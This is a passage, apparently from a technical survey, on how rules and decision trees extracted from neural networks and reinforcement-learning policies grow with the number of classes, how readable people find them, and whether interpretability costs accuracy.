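The simplified game also shows how one rare situation can add a rule. The 31-node tree scored perfectly in testing, but a formal check found that it could miss a ball that started near the edge. Bastani and colleagues fixed this by adding a top node to choose a safer action in that situation, which made the tree larger even though the number of actions stayed at three.

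### Policy trees in 2025 and 2026

*Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (Ringer and Tokic, 2026) extracted trees with up to 1,024 leaves for ten control tasks, then removed branches while checking the effect on reward. The tree for balancing a pole grew much larger than necessary when the limit allowed it, but a pruned tree with six leaves performed as well. The tree for driving a car out of a valley never grew beyond 340 leaves, even with a limit of 2,048. The size of an unpruned tree can therefore reflect the size limit more than the task.

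For two simulated robots, even trees with 1,024 leaves got lower rewards than the network. The reward was 5,023 for the half-cheetah's tree, compared with 8,898 for the network, and 1,815 for a two-legged walker's tree, compared with 3,917. The walker's policy sets six forces at once, and a single tree needs a different leaf for every combination of forces it uses, just as whole-pattern rules need a different label for every combination of switches. Separate trees for the six forces might be smaller, as separate reports for the ten switches are.

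Other control tasks need far fewer rules. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* (2025), trees with at most 31 decision nodes came close to the network's performance. The training data covered only two months and the test data two weeks, so they may include only a limited range of weather.

The choice of inputs can matter more than their number. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) extracts trees from policies for teams of five to seven drones that communicate while searching for targets. Each drone apparently has only five actions, but its tree had about 1,801 leaves when limited to 15 levels and 4,201 when limited to 20.

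The trees matched the network in 78.2% of cases when they used the 14 numbers that each drone observes directly. Farooq and Iqbal then designed 50 features, such as the distance to the nearest target, and fidelity rose to 97.9%. The trees used between 32 and 38 of these features, so more inputs made the network easier to describe. One condition can test a distance that is given as an input, but a tree that has only coordinates must approximate it in many steps, as C5 did with the curve.

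A larger set of extracted rules does not always match the network more closely. Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, extracted a tree with 100 leaves that agreed with the network's first choice in 78.3% of test situations. A forest of 100 trees, with 190,628 nodes in total, agreed in 63.3%. They describe the policy's main behaviour as a few checks of how substations are connected that lead to just two switching actions.

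A policy can use far fewer actions than are available, sometimes only one. *ReShap* (2026) includes policies for the games Ms. Pac-Man and Road Runner that chose the same action in every recorded situation, so each tree was a single leaf. There were more than 170,000 recorded situations for Ms. Pac-Man and 270,000 for Road Runner. Such policies are easy to explain, but they probably play badly.

In driving, a few actions have to cover many situations. A car can steer, accelerate and brake on highways, on-ramps, roundabouts and junctions without traffic lights. *Evaluating Scenario-based Decision-making for Interactive Autonomous Driving Using Rational Criteria* (2025) reviews methods for these scenarios and argues that they need different decision-making algorithms.

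*Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) limits the task to a simulated highway and varies the number of lanes and whether the car can change speed. The car can take at most five actions, which are to move left, move right, accelerate, brake or do nothing. The extracted trees explain a shield, which blocks actions that would violate a safe distance of 20 metres. In most cases, explaining the shield with two levels of trees took less space than with a single tree. However, the shield comes from a stated safety requirement, not from training, so its trees are only indirect evidence of how rules extracted from a driving network would grow as scenarios are added.

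## Whether longer rule sets are harder for people to understand

Most papers on rule extraction treat smaller rule sets as more interpretable, without testing them on readers. For example, Vilone and Longo (2021), in *A Quantitative Evaluation of Global, Rule-Based Explanations of Post-Hoc, Model Agnostic Methods*, compared five extraction methods, including TREPAN, using eight numerical measures and no human readers. They acknowledge that it is unknown which properties make a rule set understandable to its users. A few experiments with readers give part of the answer.

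### Meals and medicines for aliens

Padalkar and colleagues cite a single study to justify measuring interpretability by size. In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) asked people to work through small, unordered rule sets about imaginary aliens, so that nobody could answer from prior knowledge. One rule might be "if it is rainy and the alien is grumpy, or if the alien is calm, it wants dairy or vegetables". Half of the experiments were about meals and half about medicines, where a mistake would seem more serious.

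Each participant answered three kinds of question. In simulation questions, they chose a meal or medicine that followed from the rules. In verification questions, they checked whether a given recommendation fitted the rules. In counterfactual questions, they judged whether changing one fact about the alien would change the answer.

The researchers wrote the rule sets by hand and varied three things in separate experiments:

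- **Length:** 2, 5 or 10 rules, with 2 or 5 items in the part after "then".
- **New concepts:** 1, 3 or 5 combinations of conditions that recur in the rules. Each combination either had a name and a line defining it, or appeared in full wherever a rule used it.
- **Repetition:** the conditions relevant to the question appeared 2, 3, 4 or 5 times.

Lage and colleagues ran six experiments across two subject areas. They recruited 150 people for each experiment through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and told them to put accuracy first and speed second. They excluded everyone who failed the practice questions and six people who took more than five minutes on a single question, which left 367 of the 900 participants.

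The table shows the estimated effect of each change on how long participants took to answer correctly and how difficult they rated the question, from 1 (very easy) to 5 (very hard).

| Change to the rule set | Time, medicines | Time, meals | Difficulty, medicines | Difficulty, meals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more rule | +1.2 s | +1.0 s | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| One more item after "then" | +2.4 s | +1.6 s | +0.12 | +0.12 |
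| One more new concept | +6.0 s | +5.9 s | +0.18 | +0.25 |
| Concepts written out instead of named | −13.0 s | −7.9 s | −0.23 | −0.12 |
| One more repetition | +1.9 s | +0.9 s | +0.06 | +0.07 |

Going from 2 rules to 10 therefore added 8 or 9 seconds, while going from 1 new concept to 5 added about 24 seconds. The effects of repetition were not statistically significant. Length significantly affected time in only one of the two subject areas after correction for the number of tests, and the paper's text and table are inconsistent about which one. Length significantly affected perceived difficulty in both areas.

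None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues think this is because they told participants to put accuracy first, so harder rule sets slowed them down instead of causing mistakes. The study shows that people read longer rule sets more slowly and find them slightly harder, but it doesn't show that people misunderstand them.

The kind of question mattered more than the length of the rule set. In the length experiments, participants took 14 to 21 seconds longer on counterfactual questions than on simulation questions, rated them a full point harder, and got more of them wrong.

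### From ten rules to fifty-nine

The longest rule sets in these experiments had ten rules, plus up to five lines of definitions in the separate experiments on concepts. Padalkar and colleagues print a list of 59 rules for five rooms, extracted from an ordinary network. Reading time might not keep rising by one second per rule between ten rules and 59, because a reader may lose track or give up.

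Lage and colleagues lengthened the "then" part of the rules, because participants could quickly scan the "if" part for the relevant words. Rule-set size counts conditions in the "if" part, so the experiments also varied something slightly different.

The result for new concepts is more relevant to extracted rules. An exception such as ab1 in the nine-rule list is a named concept with its own definition, the form that slowed readers down most. Such exceptions are also the part that grows fastest with the number of rooms in the lists printed for ordinary networks.

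However, the comparison probably overstates how much harder exceptions make rules to understand. Participants had to work out every concept to reach the correct answer, according to the technical report on the same experiments, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019). Someone checking one photograph against a rule list can skip the exceptions that belong to other rules.

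Lage and colleagues expected named concepts to help, but people were faster when the rules spelled the concepts out. They suggest that the extra lines for named concepts make a rule set harder to scan, or that people prefer one long line to two short ones. With ab1 spelled out, rule 1 of the nine-rule list would read "if cabinet2 is active, and either cabinet1 is active or bed1 is not, the label is kitchen". Rule 9 would then be unnecessary, and the list would shrink from 11 conditions to 10. Spelling out exceptions would be much less practical in the printed five-room lists, where some exceptions have exceptions of their own.

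Named concepts may also work better if the names mean something to the reader, unlike a name such as "ab1". Lage and colleagues cite an experiment by Schmid and others in which people were sometimes faster when they could recognise the intermediate predicates.

### Tables and trees

Other experiments compared formats or varied the shape of a decision tree. In *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models* (2011), Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues tested business students who had never used any of the three formats. The students classified cases, checked whether a model agreed with a statement, and judged whether two models were equivalent. The researchers measured the students' accuracy, speed and confidence.

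The students did best with decision tables in which exactly one row applies to each case. The problem had only two classes, though, and tables grow quickly with the number of predicates. A table for the eight filters in the nine-rule list would have 256 rows before merging any rows.

In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) tested 69 researchers, university staff and students, 52 of whom completed the whole survey. All the trees sorted animals into classes such as mammals, birds and fish, using familiar attributes such as whether the animal has feathers. The trees had between 3 and 11 leaves, and each split had two to four branches.

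The researchers also varied question depth, the depth of the deepest leaf that someone has to reach to answer the question. This mattered most. When respondents classified an animal, greater question depth significantly increased the answer time in 13 of 18 comparisons and the perceived difficulty in 16. More leaves also made questions slower to answer and harder, but only when the question was not trivial. A large tree can therefore be easy to use if the answer is near the top.

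As in the alien experiments, the task made a large difference. Respondents were right 98% of the time when they classified an animal, but only 73% of the time when they had to find an unusual property within a class, such as that some birds can't fly. On the second task, data mining experts were right 89% of the time and students 64%.

Some studies suggest that larger models can be easier to understand, but the evidence is mixed. Lage and colleagues cite three such studies. In one, Kulesza and others found that more complete explanations helped people understand how a recommendation system worked. In another, Allahyari and Lavesson had students compare pairs of models. But Piltaver and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that more complex models are harder to understand, so it only weakly supports either view. Lage and colleagues also cite an experiment on predicting house prices in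 which people found longer models harder to simulate.

None of the three main experiments measured the effect of adding classes. Lage and colleagues kept the categories of food and medicine the same throughout, Huysmans and colleagues used two classes, and Piltaver and colleagues used seven for every tree. Piltaver's smallest trees could include at most three of the seven, so trees with more leaves probably included more classes, but the study didn't separate the effects of leaves and classes. The claim that more classes make rules harder to understand therefore depends on two separate findings, that extra classes lengthen rule sets and that people read longer rule sets more slowly.

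### Reading everything, one class or one decision

How much of a rule set someone has to read depends on what they want to know. An auditor deciding whether to replace a network with its rules may need to understand the whole set. Someone worried about how the network recognises bathrooms only needs to check the rules for that class, and someone disputing the label of a single photograph only needs to check the rules behind that decision.

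Padalkar and colleagues argue that a long list of rules matters less to an expert who is checking one decision. Their rules can run in s(CASP), a program that finds the label and prints the chain of conditions and exceptions behind it, so the expert doesn't have to search the list for the rule that applied.

Piltaver and colleagues' results support this argument, since question depth affected their respondents more than the number of leaves. In a balanced tree with one leaf per class, each decision takes five or six tests with 43 classes, and nine or ten with 1,000. Real trees are usually deeper, but a single decision still uses far fewer tests than the whole tree contains. In the experiment with 26 letters, the C5.0 rules that imitated the network had about 3,500 conditions in total, but an average of only 7.5 per rule.

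*A Comparison Study on Rule Extraction from Neural Network Ensembles* (Bologna and Hayashi, 2018) describes Freitas's measure of "prediction-explanation size", which depends strongly on the average number of conditions per rule. By this measure, extra classes make a rule set only slightly harder to interpret if they add rules without making the rules longer.

Checking one class should take an intermediate amount of reading, because in an unordered rule set the reader only needs the rules that assign that class. With Elite BackProp, the lists had about six conditions per room regardless of the number of rooms. If the rules had been unordered and just as short, checking one room would have taken no longer with ten rooms than with two.

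But these are ordered lists, so the reader also has to know which earlier rules could assign a different label first. In the nine-rule list, rules 3, 4 and 7 assign "bathroom". Rules 1, 2, 5 and 6 can all assign a different label before rule 7 applies, and rule 1 depends on the exception in rule 9. The reader therefore needs every rule except rule 8 to work out when the list assigns "bathroom". The reader needs all nine rules for "kitchen" and seven for "bedroom".

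### The conditions that a list leaves out

In a rule list, the i-th rule also asserts that none of the i − 1 rules above it applied. The shortest possible list for k classes has k − 1 rules with one condition each, plus a default. If every rule had to stand on its own, rule i would need i conditions, namely its own and the opposite of each earlier one. The default would need k − 1. The total would be

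(1 + 2 + … + (k − 1)) + (k − 1) = (k − 1)(k + 2) / 2.

| Classes | Conditions written in the list | Conditions if every rule stands alone |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 10 | 9 | 54 |
| 43 | 42 | 945 |
| 1,000 | 999 | 500,499 |

The written list grows in proportion to the number of classes, while the full set of conditions grows roughly with the square of that number. If an earlier rule has several conditions, its opposite is also harder to state. A photograph does not match the rule "if a and b" if either a or b is false, so the reader has to consider both possibilities.

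These totals are the worst case, because some of the unwritten conditions may be redundant. For parcels in 43 price bands, for example, 84 conditions are enough. If no photograph shows both a toilet and an oven, the order of the toilet and oven rules doesn't matter. But a reader who sees only "wall2" and "bed2" can't tell whether both filters are ever active in the same photograph.

Bologna and Hayashi say that long ordered rule sets are hard to understand because each rule after the first has an unwritten condition that no earlier rule applies. Unordered rule sets usually have more rules and more conditions, but the reader can examine each rule separately. Comparing rule sets by size alone therefore favours ordered ones, since it doesn't count their unwritten conditions. Lage and colleagues chose unordered rules for their experiments partly because Lakkaraju and others had found that people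 described a model's decision boundaries faster and more accurately with unordered rules than with ordered ones.

A reader can examine each unordered rule in isolation but can't always predict the label from the rules alone. In Bologna and Hayashi's method, if rules for different classes apply to the same input, the network's own label determines which of them count as the explanation. If no rule applies, the network gives the label without an explanation.

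Order can also help a reader who has little time. Padalkar and colleagues order their lists by how many training images each rule covers, so the top rules show the main distinctions between the classes. They consider these rules ideal for spotting biases. The top rules also have the fewest unwritten conditions, so they are the easiest to read correctly.

### Eighteen filters named "bed"

A reader also has to know what each predicate means. Without class-specific training, NeSyFOLD's rule lists for the 43 traffic signs used 206 predicates on average. Each predicate stands for a filter that at first has only a number, such as filter 52, and a person or a program has to name it.

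Padalkar and colleagues automated the naming by comparing the region where a filter responded with hand-drawn outlines of objects. For each outlined object in a filter's ten strongest images, their program calculates

score = pixels of the object inside the region / pixels in the region.

It adds up each object's scores over the ten images and rescales the totals. The filter is named after the object with the highest total and any others within a set margin of it. If cabinets score 0.5, doors 0.4 and drawers 0.1, a margin of 0.1 gives the name "cabinets1_door1".

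One filter in the printed lists is named "sink1_wall1_toilet1". When it is active, the reader can't tell which of the three objects the network has detected, or whether the filter responds to something they share, such as white surfaces. A narrower margin would shorten the name but might drop an object that matters. Padalkar and colleagues found that names fitted the images more often with wider margins, which is unsurprising because they counted a name as fitting if even one of its objects was visible in the region.

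The method also requires images in which people have outlined the objects. Padalkar and colleagues took theirs from ADE20k, a collection that covers scenes like the rooms and roads, and they acknowledge that many subjects have no similar collection. Without one, someone has to name the filters by hand. At ten images per filter, that means looking at 160 images for two types of room, 840 for ten types and 2,060 for the signs. Elite BackProp reduces the last figure to 580.

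Even automatic names become less useful as the number of filters grows. The two-room list from an ordinary network has seven filters named "bed", and the five-room list has eighteen, from bed1 to bed18. One of its rules assigns "bedroom" if bed18 is active, window1 is not and exception 50 does not hold. The reader knows that bed18 has something to do with beds, but not how it differs from the other seventeen. Participants in Lage and colleagues' experiments didn't face this problem, because the rules they read used everyday words and came with a list of which foods or medicines belonged to each category.

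Examples from Padalkar and colleagues suggest that rules make less intuitive sense more because of the choice of filters than because of falling accuracy, the cause the researchers give. For desert roads, forest roads and streets, the rule list from an ordinary network uses 18 filters, 15 of which are named "building". It assigns "forest road" if building8 is active and no earlier rule applies, and "desert road" if building7 is.

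The naming method may be part of the cause. It gives large objects higher scores because the score measures how much of the region an object fills. ADE20k also has outlines for only a few images of each kind of scene, so some of the ten images used to name a desert-road filter may show other places.

The printed Elite BackProp list for the same three scenes has only six rules:

1. If building1 is active, the label is street.
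2. If trees1 is active, forest road.
3. If sky2 is active, desert road.
4. If tree1 is active, forest road.
5. If building2 is not active and sky1 is, desert road.
6. If building2 is active, street.

Most people could guess why these rules work. Yet over five runs on these scenes, the rules were 92% accurate with ordinary training and 91% accurate with Elite BackProp. Neither the number of classes nor a difference in accuracy can explain why only one of the lists makes sense.

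## The trade-off between accuracy and interpretability

People use the phrase "trade-off between accuracy and interpretability" for two different claims. The first is that the smaller the rule set extracted from a network, the less often the rules match the network's predictions, which is almost true by definition. Researchers dispute the second claim, that models people can read are in general less accurate than models they can't.

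### The best fidelity at each size

Let F_k(s) be the highest fidelity that any rule set with at most s conditions can reach for a network with k classes, using a given collection of predicates. F_k(s) never falls as s grows, because a higher limit still permits every smaller rule set. At s = 0, the only rule is a default label, so F_k(0) is the share of inputs that get the network's most common label, or 1/k if all labels are equally common. The claim that rules become harder to interpret as classes are added then means that, for a fixed s, F_k(s) falls as k grows, so reaching the same fidelity takes more conditions.

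The maximum fidelity of a very small rule set falls as the number of classes grows. A list with s conditions can output at most s + 1 labels, including the default. If the network gives its k labels equally often, F_k(s) is at most (s + 1)/k. A list with nine conditions might match a ten-class network on every input, but it can match a 43-class network on at most 23% of inputs.

For larger rule sets, the effect of adding classes depends on where they come from. Suppose someone splits the label "bedroom" into "bedroom with a cot" and "bedroom without a cot". If we take the best rules for the finer labels and replace both labels with "bedroom", every match is still a match. Splitting a label can therefore lower the curve or leave it unchanged, but cannot raise it at any size.

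Adding classes can raise fidelity when the new classes come with new inputs. Suppose rules match a network on 70% of inputs from two classes, and a third, equally common class is added. If a predicate is true of all inputs in that class and no others, adding one condition to the top of the rule list raises fidelity to 80%.

Each published result is a single point on or below the curve, since a rule learner may miss the best rules. In the room experiments with Elite BackProp, the rules went from 12 conditions and 93% fidelity with two rooms to 65 conditions and 49% fidelity with ten. Fidelity never falls along a single curve as the number of conditions grows, so the fidelity the method achieved at a given size got worse. The result for 43 signs, with 99 conditions and 85% fidelity, could lie on the same curve as the ten-room result or on a higher one.

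### Larger and smaller rule sets for the same task

Townsend and colleagues varied the size of ERIC's rule sets while keeping the number of classes at three. They let the trees grow to depths from 1 to 5, using filters from each of the last six convolutional layers of VGG16, and averaged the results over their ten sets of road scenes. Deeper trees gave higher fidelity and accuracy but larger rule sets. Across all depths and layers, the rules were about 15 points less accurate than the networks on validation photographs. The best setting was depth 5 on the last layer, where the average loss was 10 points. Trees deeper than 5, which they did not try, might have done better.

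Later layers generally gave higher fidelity with almost no change in size, so the trade-off curve depends on the predicates as well as on k. The shorter and apparently more faithful lists from Elite BackProp suggest that class-specific training also shifts the curve.

A larger rule set can also be less accurate. When Townsend and colleagues chained rules through several layers, the rule sets grew exponentially while accuracy fell, presumably because binarising each extra layer lost more information. The trade-off applies to the most accurate rule set of each size, which a method may not find.

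*NN2Rules* puts accuracy first and produces a list of rules that always matches the network. It works on networks whose inputs are categories, such as a colour that is either red or yellow. The method finds the combinations of categories that switch on each unit in the first hidden layer. Each combination determines the weighted sum that the unit outputs. The method passes these sums to the next layer and repeats the process. In a small example, it reduces a network that judges whether tomatoes are ripe to two rules, one for big red tomatoes and one for medium red tomatoes. All others count as unripe.

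The experiments used four two-class tasks and networks with hidden layers of six and three units. The researchers then shortened each rule list by dropping rules that matched no training example. The counts in the table include only the rules for the positive class, such as "high income".

| Task | Rules in full list | Rules in short list | Fidelity of short list | Its fidelity where the network is wrong |
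|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a person's income high? | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2% | 98.2% |
| Does a woman use contraception? | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9% | 93.3% |
| Does a nursery admit a child? | 280 | 242 | 98.5% | 53.1% |
| Is a car acceptable? | 182 | 163 | 94.5% | 53.8% |

Dropping 96% of the rules lowered fidelity by less than one point for incomes, but dropping only 10% lowered it by more than five points for cars. The curve of fidelity against the number of rules can therefore have very different shapes for the same number of classes.

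The full lists are probably longer than exact lists need to be. The method always tests the inputs in the same order, so a rule that depends only on the fourth input must also mention the first three. This breaks one general rule into many longer ones that each cover fewer cases.

### When the network is wrong

The last column matters for debugging a network, because the network's mistakes are the cases that most need explaining. For nurseries and cars, the short lists gave a different label from the network on almost half of its mistakes. With only two classes, the rules must be right whenever they disagree with a wrong label, so these mismatches made the rules more accurate.

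Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, argues that this conflict is unavoidable. When the network mislabels an input, rules that copy the mistake lose accuracy, and rules that correct it lose fidelity. If the network is wrong on a share e of inputs, the rules can score on both measures for the other 1 − e but on only one measure for these. Therefore,

fidelity + accuracy ≤ 2(1 − e) + e = 2 − e.

The sum can be at most 1.97 for the two-room network, which was 97% accurate, and at most 1.70 for the ten-room network, which was 70% accurate. The conflict therefore gets worse if extra classes make the network less accurate.

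However, it explains little of the low fidelity on the ten rooms. With Elite BackProp, the rules had a fidelity of 0.49 and an accuracy of 0.44. They disagreed with the network on 51% of photographs, but the network was wrong on only about 30%. So the network was right and the rules were wrong on at least 21% of photographs.

Zhou recommends choosing between accuracy and fidelity according to the goal. People who use the network only as a tool for getting an accurate, readable model should ignore fidelity, and they may do just as well by training such a model directly, without the network. Those who want to understand the network should instead ignore accuracy, because rules that are more accurate than the network don't show how it actually behaves.

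### Rudin's case against a general trade-off

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability must conflict. She reports that simple classifiers often predict about as well as deep networks when the data are tables of meaningful inputs, such as age or number of past offences.

She also objects to using extracted explanations for high-stakes decisions, because an explanation that matches a network on 90% of cases is wrong about the other 10%, and one that matches on every case makes the network unnecessary. The second point is harder to apply to the 12,802 rules for incomes, which match the network exactly but are far too many to read as a whole.

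Her best-known example is predicting whether someone will be arrested within two years. CORELS, a program that searches for the best possible rule list, produced three rules, which predict an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County in Florida, this list was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial risk score that uses more than 130 factors.

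Comparing interpretable models with COMPAS gives only weak evidence against a trade-off, though, because experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin thinks its formula would be interpretable if the company published it. Her stronger evidence is that standard machine learning methods also predict reoffending about as accurately as interpretable models. She reports that black boxes did no better than interpretable models in a 2018 contest on predicting credit default.

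Rudin adds that readable models can lead to better predictions. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, different algorithms performed within 1% of each other on a fixed data set. Because the team could interpret the results, they were able to correct the data and drop false assumptions, which improved performance far more than changing the algorithm did.

*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) accepts that accuracy almost always trades off with sparsity, meaning how few parts a model has, especially when the model is extremely small. But it finds no evidence of a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability when the whole process of preparing and analysing data is considered. These claims are compatible for models in general, but the distinction helps less with extracted rules, because researchers usually measure their interpretability by size,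 which is a form of sparsity.

By contrast, *The Price of Interpretability* (2019) treats the loss of accuracy as a real drawback and notes that many practitioners would rather explain a black box afterwards than give up its accuracy. Rudin's examples show that this loss can be close to zero, but not how often it is.

### How far the evidence reaches beyond two classes

The arrest and credit examples each have two outcomes, so they say little about problems with many classes. Rudin's own formula for choosing a rule list shows why the difference matters. It minimises

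share of training examples misclassified + λ × size,

where λ is the accuracy a user would give up to make the model one unit smaller. CORELS measures size by the number of rules. If λ is 0.01, a rule is worth keeping only if it removes at least one percentage point of error.

A rule can correctly classify only inputs from the class it assigns. With k equally common classes, each class contains 1/k of all inputs, so the best list has at most 1/(kλ) rules per class, where λ is the penalty per rule. At λ = 0.01, the limit is 50 rules per class with two classes, ten with ten classes and two with 43. With 200 classes, no rule can add enough accuracy to offset its penalty, so the best list is a default label, which is right 0.5% of the time. To keep a useful model as k grows, the user has to lower λ and accept a longer list.

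Some tests with more classes support Rudin. On the 43 traffic signs, Padalkar and Gupta's 2025 rules for a vision transformer were almost as accurate as an ordinary transformer. But a neural network still computed the predicates, so only the last step was readable. For images, Rudin recommends networks that compare parts of a picture with parts of training pictures. She doesn't claim that short rules over pixels can replace deep networks.

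The letter data, a table with 26 classes, are a harder case for her argument. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues' network classified 95% of the test letters correctly, while RIPPER's rules classified about 84% correctly in Fürnkranz's tests. His pairwise rules narrowed the gap, but they required 650 rule sets, too many to read easily.

Rudin could reply that measurements of a letter's shape are not the naturally meaningful inputs she has in mind, and that better inputs might close the gap. Baugh and colleagues' rules for 200 bird species are consistent with that reply, since they used meaningful attributes. However, all examples of a species had the same description, which made the task unusually easy.

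Decision trees can also perform worse than networks on control tasks with continuous actions. In Ringer and Tokic's 2026 experiments, a tree with 1,024 leaves earned little more than half the network's reward on the simulated half-cheetah. Another readable policy might do better, because this tree had to imitate the network and test one input at a time.

### The argument from many accurate models

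Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, offer a reason to expect that accurate, simple models exist. Many different models often fit the same data almost equally well. They call these models the Rashomon set, defined as every model in a chosen family whose training loss is within a margin θ of the best model's. If this set is large, it may well include a simple model.

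One version of the argument assumes that the simple models are a random sample of n models from the family. If a share R of the family is accurate, the probability that none of the simple models is accurate is about (1 − R)ⁿ. With 1,000 simple models, there is a 99% chance that at least one is accurate if R is about 0.46%.

Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that nobody chooses simple models at random. Another of their theorems instead assumes that every model in the Rashomon set has a simple model close to it, and that small changes to a model change its loss only slightly. Under these conditions, a large enough Rashomon set must contain several simple models.

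The first assumption is hard to satisfy with short rule lists when there are many classes. For example, if an accurate network assigns 43 labels equally often, no list of nine conditions can closely match its predictions. The theorem could still apply to longer lists, but it would no longer guarantee a model that is easy to read.

Adding classes can also make accurate models a smaller share of the model family. The leaves of a ten-leaf tree with fixed splits can be labeled in 1,024 ways with two classes and in 10 billion ways with ten. If only one label is acceptable at each leaf, the accurate share falls from 1 in 1,024 to 1 in 10 billion. A simple, accurate model may still exist, but the size of the Rashomon set no longer gives much reason to expect one.

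Semenova and colleagues found the same pattern in all 52 data sets they examined, 38 of which were classification problems. As they allowed more complex models, such as deeper trees, training error fell at first. It then levelled off, while accurate models became a smaller share of all the models allowed. This suggests a trade-off for very small models that largely disappears past a turning point. More classes should move that point towards deeper trees, since a tree needs at least four levels to output ten labels and six to output 43. Comparing the turning points of data sets with different numbers of classes would test this.

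*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) also found, on 19 data sets, that good models make up a larger share of simpler families. But Semenova and colleagues count a model as good if it performs nearly as well as the best in its own family. With ten equally common classes, a tree with one split can correctly classify at most 20% of inputs. Many such trees may come close to 20% and so count as good, even though they would be too inaccurate to use.

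### One leaf for each cluster

Clustering, the task of sorting unlabelled points into k groups, provides the closest thing to a proof that readability sacrifices more accuracy as k grows. In the k-medians version, each group has a centre, and the aim is to minimise the total distance from the points to their centres, where distance is the sum of the absolute differences along each input.

Dasgupta, Moshkovitz and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable k-Means and k-Medians Clustering*, asked how much the clustering cost rises if a decision tree has to define the clusters. Each split tests one input against a threshold, and each cluster gets exactly one leaf. The "price of explainability" is the worst-case ratio of the best such tree's cost to that of the best unrestricted clustering.

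For two clusters, they proved that the price is at most 2. For more clusters, they showed that it grows at least in proportion to log k and at most in proportion to k. Gupta, Pittu and colleagues (2023), in *The Price of Explainability for Clustering*, then proved that it is at most

1 + H(k − 1), where H(n) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n.

The upper bound on a tree's clustering cost, relative to the optimum, is 2 for two clusters, 3.8 for ten, 5.3 for 43 and 8.5 for 1,000. The bound cannot be much lower because, when the number of clusters k is large, some data sets provably force every tree to have a cost nearly ln k times the optimum.

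The upper bound comes from a simple algorithm that starts with the best unrestricted clustering and picks thresholds at random from those that separate centres, until every centre has its own leaf. A random threshold is more likely to fall in a long gap than in a short one. Suppose a point is at distance 1 from its own centre, and the other k − 1 centres are all at a large distance D in different directions. If j of those centres are still on the point's side, the next cut separates the point from its own centre with probability 1/(1 + jD), or roughly 1/(jD).

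If that happens, the point is assigned to a centre at distance D, so the risk adds about D × 1/(jD) = 1/j to its expected distance from its centre. As the cuts remove the distant centres one at a time, j falls from k − 1 to 1, and these additions sum to H(k − 1). Adding the original distance of 1 gives the bound. Each extra cluster adds another chance of a bad cut, but a smaller one than the last. The hard part of the proof is showing that no other arrangement of centres is worse.

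Choosing the thresholds more carefully cannot prevent the growth. Gupta and colleagues outline an example from Dasgupta and colleagues with k centres at random corners of a cube in d dimensions. Each centre has d points around it, each differing from the centre by 1 along a different dimension. In the best clustering, the distances from points to their centres therefore add up to dk. Any cut separates each centre in the branch it splits from one of its points, and that point ends up about d/2 from its new centre.

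A centre at depth m in the tree therefore loses about m points. The total number of lost points is the sum of the leaf depths, which is also the number of conditions when the tree is written as rules. This sum is at least k log₂ k, so the added cost is at least about ½ log₂ k times the optimum.

The growth rate depends on how error is measured. The k-means version squares the distances, so points assigned to distant centers add much more to the error. Its penalty for interpretability grows at least in proportion to k and at most in proportion to k ln ln k.

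None of this settles the question for classifiers, because clustering cost does not measure fidelity. Dasgupta and colleagues describe two clusters of 500 points each and a third containing only two outliers, far from both. They label the points by cluster and train a standard decision tree on the labels, much as pedagogical extraction does with a network's labels. With three leaves, the tree puts one outlier in a large cluster. The cost grows without limit as the outliers move further away, yet the tree mislabels only one of the 1,002 points, a fidelity of 99.9%. Conversely, confusing two clusters with almost identical centres adds little to the cost but can greatly lower fidelity.

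The theorem also allows only one leaf per cluster, while an extracted tree can use many leaves for a class. It describes the worst possible data, and Gupta and colleagues note that practical data often have good explainable clusterings, although they prove that finding a nearly optimal one is computationally hard in general. Finally, the theorem treats the inputs as fixed. In the cube example, no single input marks one cluster, but class-specific training can give a network filters that each mark one class.

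## Forms of explanation that stay small with many classes

A complete rule set for 1,000 classes needs at least 999 conditions, whichever method extracts it. The part a person has to read can be much shorter, but each way of shortening it loses something.

### Arranging the classes in a hierarchy

Suppose 1,000 classes form ten groups, each with ten subgroups of ten classes. A classifier can then pick a group, a subgroup and a class. The hierarchy contains 111 ten-way decisions (1 + 10 + 100), but each input passes through only three. The explanation for why the network labelled a photograph "tabby" might be "animal, cat, tabby". The hierarchy still has 1,000 endpoints, so writing it out as rules with three conditions each would take 3,000 conditions, about three times as many as the shortest rule list.

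Real hierarchies are less even. The 1,000 classes of ImageNet come from WordNet, a database that arranges nouns from general to specific. *Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs* (2026) prunes WordNet to a tree with 816 groups above the 1,000 classes. Some classes belong to several groups, so the pruning also removes correct links. *To Each Metric Its Decoding* (2025) describes a tree for 608 of the classes, with 235 groups and a depth of 12, so one path can be much longer than three decisions.

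Keeping only the broad groups gives a smaller vocabulary. *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026) labels the ImageNet classes with 55 WordNet concepts, such as "plant", "tool" and "vehicle". In a strict tree, the most specific concept that applies to a class determines all the others, so 55 concepts allow at most 56 different descriptions. A model needs more information than these labels to tell ImageNet's 1,000 classes apart.

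### Trees built from a network's own weights

*NBDT* (Wan, Dunlap and colleagues, 2020) builds the hierarchy from the network instead of a dictionary. The last layer of an ordinary classifier has a list of weights for each class, used to compute that class's score. The method merges the classes with the most similar weights, then merges the resulting groups until it has a single tree. A group's weights are the average of its classes' weights. *HCL-FF* (2026) builds class hierarchies in much the same way.

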